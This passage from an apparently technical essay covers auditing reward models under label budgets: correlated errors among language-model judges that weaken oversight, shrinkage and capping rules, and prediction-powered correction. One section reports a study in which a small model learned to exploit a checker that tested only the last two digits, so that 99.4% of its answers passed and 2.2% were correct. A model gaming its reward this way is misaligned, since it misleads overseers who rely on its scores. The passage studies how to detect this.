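Another way to save audit labels is to have other language models do the auditing. This works only to the extent that their errors differ from the reward model's and from each other's.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also favoured models whose mistakes were similar to their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (41% against 51%).

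A standard formula converts shared errors into a number of independent judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a striking figure of this type, that nine leading judges carry about two votes. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth for each of 1,000 items. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

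The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People also disagree on many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the pattern also held on RewardBench preference pairs, where the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

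Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8, although its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Strong judges are still the better choice for getting the most verdicts right, but their agreement is weak evidence about the errors that remain. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring those errors with a small set of trusted labels.

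Choosing judges from different developers helps less than we might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with the formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If each wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, both do so for a share of

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If each model has an error rate p of 20%, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of cases where both are wrong only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Those correlations are the averages measured within and across model families, respectively, using one method of reading the models' internal activations. With that method, the measured share of joint errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Using more accurate models would reduce joint errors more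 than using a model from a different developer.

They also propose a check that needs no labels. An auditor gives two judges both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both judges accept both claims, they share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. The check would be of little use for auditing an ordinary reward model's choices, because the model gives each output a single score and so can never prefer both A to B and B to A.

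Some training methods discard answers on which the judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses such a filter and warns that it could exclude cases where only one judge notices a safety problem. The paper recommends auditing the resulting policy separately, particularly in health and science.

### When the auditor's own standard is noisy

Human audit labels are noisy too, and an auditor can mistake this noise for the error they are looking for. Afrin and Shihab show that if an auditor treats one judge's score as the true quality, random noise in that score looks exactly like an error shared by all the models being audited. In the running example, the squared gap between a score and a single new rating averages 420, of which 400 comes from noise in the rating.

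To measure the reward model's error without counting the raters' noise, an auditor can have two people independently rate each reply, subtract each rating from the model's score, and multiply the two differences. Over many replies the raters' noise averages out, so the average product approaches the model's true mean squared error. This works only if the raters' errors are unrelated. If two people share a weakness for flattery, or two language models used as raters had similar training, their shared mistakes would be taken for the truth.

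### What the training record cannot reveal

Overseers also monitor training itself for warning signs, such as a reward that rises suspiciously fast. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that this monitoring alone cannot always show whether a model is exploiting the checker that scores its answers. They consider a checker that accepts every right answer and possibly some wrong ones. Two versions of a task can have the same checker, prompts and starting policy, even though every accepted answer is right in one version and some accepted answers exploit the checker in the other. Because training uses only the checker's verdicts, it produces the same answers, rewards and updates in both.

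An alarm based on that record therefore goes off as often when nothing is wrong as when the policy is exploiting the reward. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. No automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer exploiting answers without sometimes losing right ones, because in another version of the task the exploiting answers are right and the right answers are exploiting.

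The proof covers records that contain no other evidence of correctness. A person who reads the answers has knowledge that the record lacks, and a reward model's training labels also contain some evidence, though four labels per kind provide little. The result rules out finding such errors from reward curves alone, but it does not rule out finding them through other forms of monitoring.

Moya and colleagues then added audits. They trained a small Qwen model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed the check but only 2.2% were correct.

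In the audited version, each update also made answers that the audit had found wrong less likely, in a direction chosen to leave the growth in accepted answers unchanged. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2% of answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when a quarter were audited. The conditions were favourable because there was a single, obvious exploit and the audits were always right. Having people audit a quarter of all accepted answers would also be very expensive.

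### Aiming the audit

The figure of 11,400 labels applies if the auditor checks every kind of reply equally hard. Defenders of priors can fairly reply that an audit aimed at likely trouble costs far less. Two studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey support them. In one, labels for 20% of problems prevented training from collapsing when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In the other, researchers predicted where faulty tests would accept wrong code by checking 16 sample programs per task, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these errors.

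In the running example, the prior saved 3,200 labels, and each audit below has an 80% chance of finding the error.

| Error | Audit labels in total | Does it affect choices between replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 10 points too high for every kind | 50 | No |
| Centre 10 points too high for long replies | 200 | Yes |
| The same error on any one of 1,000 common features | 630 | Yes |
| Score 12 points off for one of ten kinds that the policy favours | 370 | Yes |
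| Score 12 points off for any one of the 200 kinds | 11,400 | Yes |

An auditor could test 1,000 features and the ten kinds of output the policy produces most often with about 1,000 labels, which would leave more than two thirds of the saving in labels. The test of the policy's outputs would need repeating as the policy changes. In another study in the survey, the share of wrong answers that a checker caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

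This plan would still miss the kind of reply whose true quality is 15 points above the centre. The reward model typically scores it only 3 points above, while the highest-scoring kinds are about 6 above, so the policy rarely writes it and an audit of the replies the policy writes most often never includes it. Users miss out on the best kind of reply, and no bad output reveals the problem.

Auditing only the kinds with unusual training labels doesn't solve this. To have an 80% chance of including the kind with the error, the auditor would have to check every kind whose four training labels average more than 6.6 points from the centre, which is about 111 of the 200. At 22 labels each, that takes more than 2,400 labels, and the audit would still find the error only about 60% of the time, before any correction for the number of tests.

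If complaints or a specialist's advice narrow the search to five kinds of reply, the audit needs only 33 labels on each, or 165 in total. The counterargument therefore holds for errors that somebody can name or that the policy has begun to exploit. When an error affects an unusual kind of reply, or an unusual person, that nobody has reason to suspect, finding it can take more labels than the prior saved.

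## Limiting the bias while keeping part of the saving

If finding some of a prior's errors would take more human feedback than the prior saved, the designer can limit in advance how wrong the prior can make a score. Every such limit gives up part of the saving, and some limits make the scores better for one use but worse for another.

### Capping the pull

Efron and Morris's "limited translation" caps how far the prior may move an estimate from the case's own data. In the running example with four labels per kind, a label average has a standard error of 10 points, and the prior pulls it 80% of the way to the centre. A kind whose labels average 15 points above the centre is therefore pulled down 12 points, and one whose labels average 40 points above it is pulled down 32. A cap of one standard error reduces both pulls to 10 points, so the kinds score 5 and 30 points above the centre instead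 of 3 and 8.

The cap limits the prior's bias to 10 points and the expected squared error for any kind to 100 + 10² = 200. Without it, there is no upper limit. But the cap also raises the average squared error over all 200 kinds from 20 to 29, which is well below the 100 from using the labels alone, though slightly above the 25 from giving every kind the same score.

For the 18 baseball players, Efron and Morris tried capping the pull on each estimate at 0.68 standard errors. By their calculation, this keeps 80% of the total saving and lowers the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 times that of the player's own average to 1.52 times. The cap applies in the same way to a player who is truly unusual and to one who has had an unusual month, so it can make an estimate better or worse. Clemente's estimate rose from .290 to .351, and he went on to hit .346. Munson's early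 average of .178 was far too low, and the cap reduced the helpful pull, so his estimate fell from .244 to .218, and he went on to hit .316. Total squared error rose from 5.01 to 5.83, while a slightly looser cap lowered it to 4.49.

Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, derive the cap by assuming that most cases follow the prior but a share ε could come from any distribution, including the worst possible one. The best rule is then close to ordinary shrinkage near the centre and a constant pull further out. By their formula, a cap of one standard error in the running example corresponds to an ε of about 11%. A designer can therefore choose the cap by estimating what share of kinds might not fit the prior.

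The cap has a serious drawback in policy training, because noisy scores can again rank highest. In the earlier example, where 100 kinds have 64 labels each and 100 have four, ordinary shrinkage led the policy to a kind whose true value is about 11 points above the centre. With the cap, the top-scoring kind is one with four labels, which scores about 18 but has a true value of about 6.

A one-sided cap avoids this by limiting only how far the prior may raise a score above the average of its labels. With a cap of 10 points, a kind of answer whose labels average 40 points below the centre scores 30 below it instead of 8 below. The prior still lowers high scores by the full amount, so unusually good kinds remain underrated and users miss some good answers, but optimising the policy no longer favours greatly inflated scores. The average squared error is about 25.

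### Letting the prior yield to conflict

The robust mixture prior used in clinical trials also works for reward scores. Suppose the designer gives 90% of the starting weight to the usual prior, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 10% to a vague prior with the same centre and a standard deviation of 30. Labels far from the centre shift weight to the vague prior, which hardly pulls the estimate towards the centre.

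| Label average, points from the centre | Ordinary pull | Pull with the cap | Pull with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| 25 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 | 32 | 10 | 6 |

The next table gives the expected squared error, first averaged over kinds that follow the usual prior and then for kinds at particular distances from the centre.

| Rule | Average over all kinds | Kind 15 points out | Kind 30 points out |
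|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 20 | 148 | 580 |
| Cap of 10 points | 29 | 111 | 192 |
| Robust mixture | 23 | 127 | 280 |

The mixture gives up less of the saving than the cap because it barely changes the scores of ordinary kinds. It protects less at moderate distances, where four labels aren't enough to tell whether a kind is unusual or its raters were generous. The two rules are equally accurate at about 45 points. The mixture also has a milder form of the cap's problem in policy training, because it would give the best-looking kind with four labels a score of about 13. The ordinary cap therefore suits a report on individual topics, where a guaranteed limit matters, and the one-sided cap suits a training target.

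### Switching borrowing off where errors are dangerous

For some kinds of reply, such as advice on drug doses, a designer may want no pull from the prior at all. Setting w to 1 removes the prior's bias but raises the squared error to 100, and a noisy score is easy for a policy to exploit. The designer should therefore also collect more labels for these kinds. Twenty labels without a prior are as accurate as four with one, so each kind needs 16 extra labels. Ten kinds would need 160, or 5% of the 3,200 labels that the prior saved, and fifty would need 25%.

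The designer of a neural reward model cannot set w to 1 for a single topic, because the model uses the same parameters for every topic. Instead, the designer has to replace the model's scores for the listed kinds of reply, for example with a separately fitted correction, or keep those replies out of reward training.

Whoever writes the list decides who is exposed to the prior's errors. The designer pays for every entry and so has a reason to keep the list short. The person who approves the model should therefore be responsible for the list, with advice from specialists such as pharmacists, and should finalize it before any labels arrive. Otherwise, they will tend to pick kinds whose first few labels happened to look alarming.

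The specialists may disagree about how large the bias could be. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, model a committee that settles on a bound large enough to satisfy its most sceptical member. That seems a sensible rule for dangerous kinds. If one member thinks the bias could be any size, the committee uses the human labels alone.

### Correcting a cheap judge with human labels

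A language-model judge can score every reply for almost nothing, but its average may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses human ratings to measure the judge's error and subtract it:

estimate = judge's average over all replies + average of (human rating − judge's score) over the rated replies

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 replies an average score of 70. People rate 100 of these replies, drawn at random, and their ratings average 10 points lower than the judge's scores for the same replies. The estimated average human rating for all 10,000 replies is then 60.

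The judge's bias cancels out on average. Let H be the average rating people would give all the replies, and J the judge's average. Over many random draws of rated replies, the correction averages H − J, so adding it to J gives H on average, whatever J is. If the judge is 30 points too generous, J is 30 points higher and the correction is, on average, 30 points lower.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, give the variance for N replies that only the judge scores and n separate replies that people rate:

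variance = Var(judge's score) / N + Var(human rating − judge's score) / n

The first term is tiny if N is large. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and the gap between human and judge ratings has a standard deviation of 12, the variance falls from 400/n to 144/n. The same precision then takes 36% as many human labels, or 360 instead of 1,000.

This holds only if the rated replies are a random sample of the replies in question and the judge was not trained on their labels. The method also treats the raters' average as the truth, so it keeps any bias the raters share. And it estimates an average, so a policy can't learn from it which of two replies is better. It is most useful for measuring the average quality of a policy's outputs, with the reward model as the judge. The raters must then rate the trained policy's outputs, because training changes which errors are common.

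A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. This happens if the gap has a standard deviation of 25, which makes the variance 625/n. The usual remedy, power tuning, multiplies the judge's scores by a constant in both terms. The estimate stays unbiased for any constant chosen in advance, and with the best constant it is never less precise than the human labels alone. A correlation of 0.8 between judge and raters then gives the same 2.8-fold saving, but a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels. Disagreement between people who read the same reply also limits the saving, since no judge can predict it from the text.

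### Why small groups gain less

Each group's correction comes from its own ratings. With four ratings for a kind of reply, the correction has a variance of 144/4 = 36, which is much better than 100 but worse, on average, than the 20 from ordinary shrinkage. For the kind that is 15 points out, the corrected judge does better than shrinkage, because its error is still 36 while shrinkage has an error of 148.

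Pooling the corrections across groups brings bias back whenever the judge's error differs between groups, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. If a judge scores greetings 5 points too high and medical refusals 15 points too high, pooling would apply the same 10-point correction to both.

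Their method borrows from other groups more safely. It uses those groups' labels to learn a curve that converts the judge's scores into likely human ratings, then corrects the converted scores with the target group's own labels, which removes any bias the curve introduced. They prove that in large samples a straight-line conversion gives no gain over power tuning, so the curve has to be nonlinear to help. They used the method to test whether language models answer election questions differently when told about a user's politics or background, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The confidence intervals were narrower than those from treating each comparison separately.

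Li and Ignatiadis instead accept some bias. They correct the judge within each group, then shrink the corrected estimate towards the judge's own average for that group, more strongly where the estimate is noisy. They set the overall strength of the shrinkage using an estimate of the total error that doesn't require the true values. They tested this by estimating average ratings for groups of Amazon reviews, using the language model BERT to predict each review's rating. The percentages are the share of groups whose estimate was closer to the truth than the average of the group's human labels.

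| Estimate | Squared error, untuned BERT | Groups improved | Squared error, BERT tuned on reviews | Groups improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.0243 | – | 0.0243 | – |
| BERT's average alone | 0.0413 | 31% | 0.0039 | 75% |
| Corrected, with power tuning | 0.0106 | 70% | 0.0063 | 76% |
| Corrected, then shrunk | 0.0085 | 71% | 0.0033 | 81% |

With the better predictor, the unbiased correction was less accurate than BERT's uncorrected average. Shrinkage recovered the lost accuracy and did not fail when the predictor was poor. However, for between a fifth and a third of the groups, it gave worse estimates than the group's own labels did, and the averages don't show whether this was due to chance or to an unusual group. Emmenegger and colleagues' method can be combined with shrinkage, but only by giving up some of its guarantees for individual groups.

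### How far to trust the precise estimate

The designer often has two estimates of the same quantity, one unbiased but noisy and the other precise but possibly biased. A common practice is to use the precise one unless a test shows that the two differ significantly. Armstrong and colleagues show that this does badly when the bias is moderate, because the test often misses it.

Their main example is the effect of an extra newspaper on turnout in American presidential elections. A cautious method estimates the effect at 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. A method that is reliable only if the effect hardly varies between places and years gives 0.26, with a standard error of 0.09. The estimates differ by 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the difference isn't significant and the usual test would choose the second, more precise method.

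They propose a rule called soft thresholding. It uses the precise estimate if the gap between the two estimates is less than 0.64 of the gap's standard error, or about 0.07. Otherwise, it starts from the unbiased estimate and moves 0.07 towards the precise one, which gives 0.36 here. This again limits how far the precise estimate can pull the result. If the precise method has no bias, the squared error is about 40% lower than that of the unbiased estimate. In the worst case, it is 25% higher than that of the unbiased estimate, compared with 87% higher for the usual test.

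The rule needs an extra limit when one estimate is far more precise than the other, as is normal with a language-model judge. By Armstrong and colleagues' approximate formula, if the judge's average has 1% of the human average's variance, the threshold rises to about 1.6 standard errors. The worst-case squared error is then about 3.4 times that of the human labels alone. They suggest capping the worst case, and find that a cap 50% above the error of the human labels alone still brings large gains when the bias is small. With that cap, the pull is at most about 0.7 standard errors, or 7 points with four labels per kind.

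No rule of this type can give an approver a stronger guarantee, because any confidence interval that stays valid for every possible bias must be, on average, nearly as long as the interval from the unbiased estimate alone. Borrowing can make a score more accurate without reducing the number of labels needed to prove that accuracy.

Pershin and colleagues' bandit program continuously adjusts how much it relies on a language model's predictions, but its rule counts unavoidable noise as error. Averaging the signed errors would separate bias from noise. If readers click on a fifth of articles, the average signed error over 100 predictions has a standard error of about 0.04, so a bias of 0.15 would be detectable. Even then, the program can check predictions only for the options it chooses, and a bad prediction may keep it from ever choosing an option.

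### A shrunken baseline that leaves the gradient unbiased

Policy training also needs many generated responses, and shrinkage can reduce that number without biasing what the policy learns. The baseline, the group average that the training program subtracts from each reward, is noisy when there are only a few responses per prompt.

A wrong baseline does not bias the policy update as long as it does not depend on the response being scored. Suppose a policy gives answer A 25% of the time and answer B 75% of the time. The update multiplies (reward − baseline) by the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled answer changes as A's probability increases. That rate is 1/0.25 = 4 for A and −1/0.75 ≈ −1.33 for B, so its average is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × (1/0.75) = 0. Subtracting the same number from both rewards therefore leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its noise.

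Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, use this freedom to shrink the baseline:

baseline = (1 − λ) × average reward of the prompt's other responses + λ × average reward on the other prompts

The weight on the shared average, λ, is estimated from the other prompts. Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the baseline doesn't change the expected update.

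Shrinking the baseline cut its squared error as an estimate of the true average reward by 39% with two responses per prompt and by 13% with eight. It also cut the variance of the updates by 11% to 67% in four training runs. The gains in the finished policy were smaller. With two responses per question, a small Qwen model trained on school mathematics scored 55.2% with the shrunken baseline and 54.5% with the unshrunken one. With eight, the scores were 58.9% and 58.3% respectively.

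Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, shrink the baseline in a similar way but leave the response's own reward in it. They claim only that the update becomes consistent as training goes on. Including that reward mostly shortens each step. With eight responses and a λ of 0.2, the expected step before any rescaling points in the same direction and is 90% as long as it would be with the reward left out. Their baseline also helps when every response to a prompt fails. Subtracting the prompt's own average would leave nothing to learn from, whereas a baseline pulled towards the overall success rate penalises each failure.

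Both methods used automatic checks of whether answers were right as rewards. They make training follow the reward more steadily, so they would not correct a reward model that overrates long replies. They also save computation rather than human labels.

### Dividing 1,000 labels between training and audit

Suppose the designer of the running example can buy 1,000 ratings for the 200 kinds of reply.

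| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Audit of a suspected feature, such as length | 200 |
| Ten dangerous kinds, 20 labels each, no prior | 200 |
| Reserve for the trained policy's outputs | 220 |
| The other 190 kinds, two labels each, with the prior | 380 |

1. Set the size of the audit first, because training can absorb any number of labels. The approver names the smallest error that would change the decision, say 8 points between long and short replies. As in the earlier audit of length, that takes about 200 labels. An error of 5 points would take about 500.

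2. List the dangerous kinds and buy 20 labels for each. This gives them the accuracy that four labels and a prior would give an ordinary kind, without the prior's bias.

3. Keep 220 labels unspent until the policy has been trained, since nobody knows beforehand which kinds it will favour. They pay for about 36 labels on each of its six most frequent kinds, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point error in a given one of them.

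4. Spread the remaining 380 labels thinly. With the right prior, two labels per kind give an average squared error of 22, and buying twice as many would lower it only to 20. The main value of these labels is that together they fix the centre to within about a point and show how features such as length affect ratings.

5. Take the spread τ from earlier data if possible, and round it up. Two labels per kind measure τ² with a standard error almost as large as τ² itself, and assuming too small a spread is the more harmful mistake. If some kinds may lie far from the centre, use the robust mixture, which raises the average squared error to about 28. A cap of one standard error would raise it to about 46, because the standard error is now 14 points.

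6. Draw the audit replies at random within the long and short groups, and lock their labels away before training starts. Different raters should supply them, so that one person's habits don't enter both the scores and the check. A cheap judge can make the audit more sensitive. If its gap from human ratings has a standard deviation of 12, the same 200 labels can detect a difference of about 5 points instead of 8.

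7. If the audit finds an error, use its labels to correct the scores, and from then on count them as training labels. A model adjusted to fit an audit will pass that audit even if the correction is wrong elsewhere. Fresh ratings have to confirm the repair, and they come out of the reserve, which leaves fewer for checking what the policy writes.
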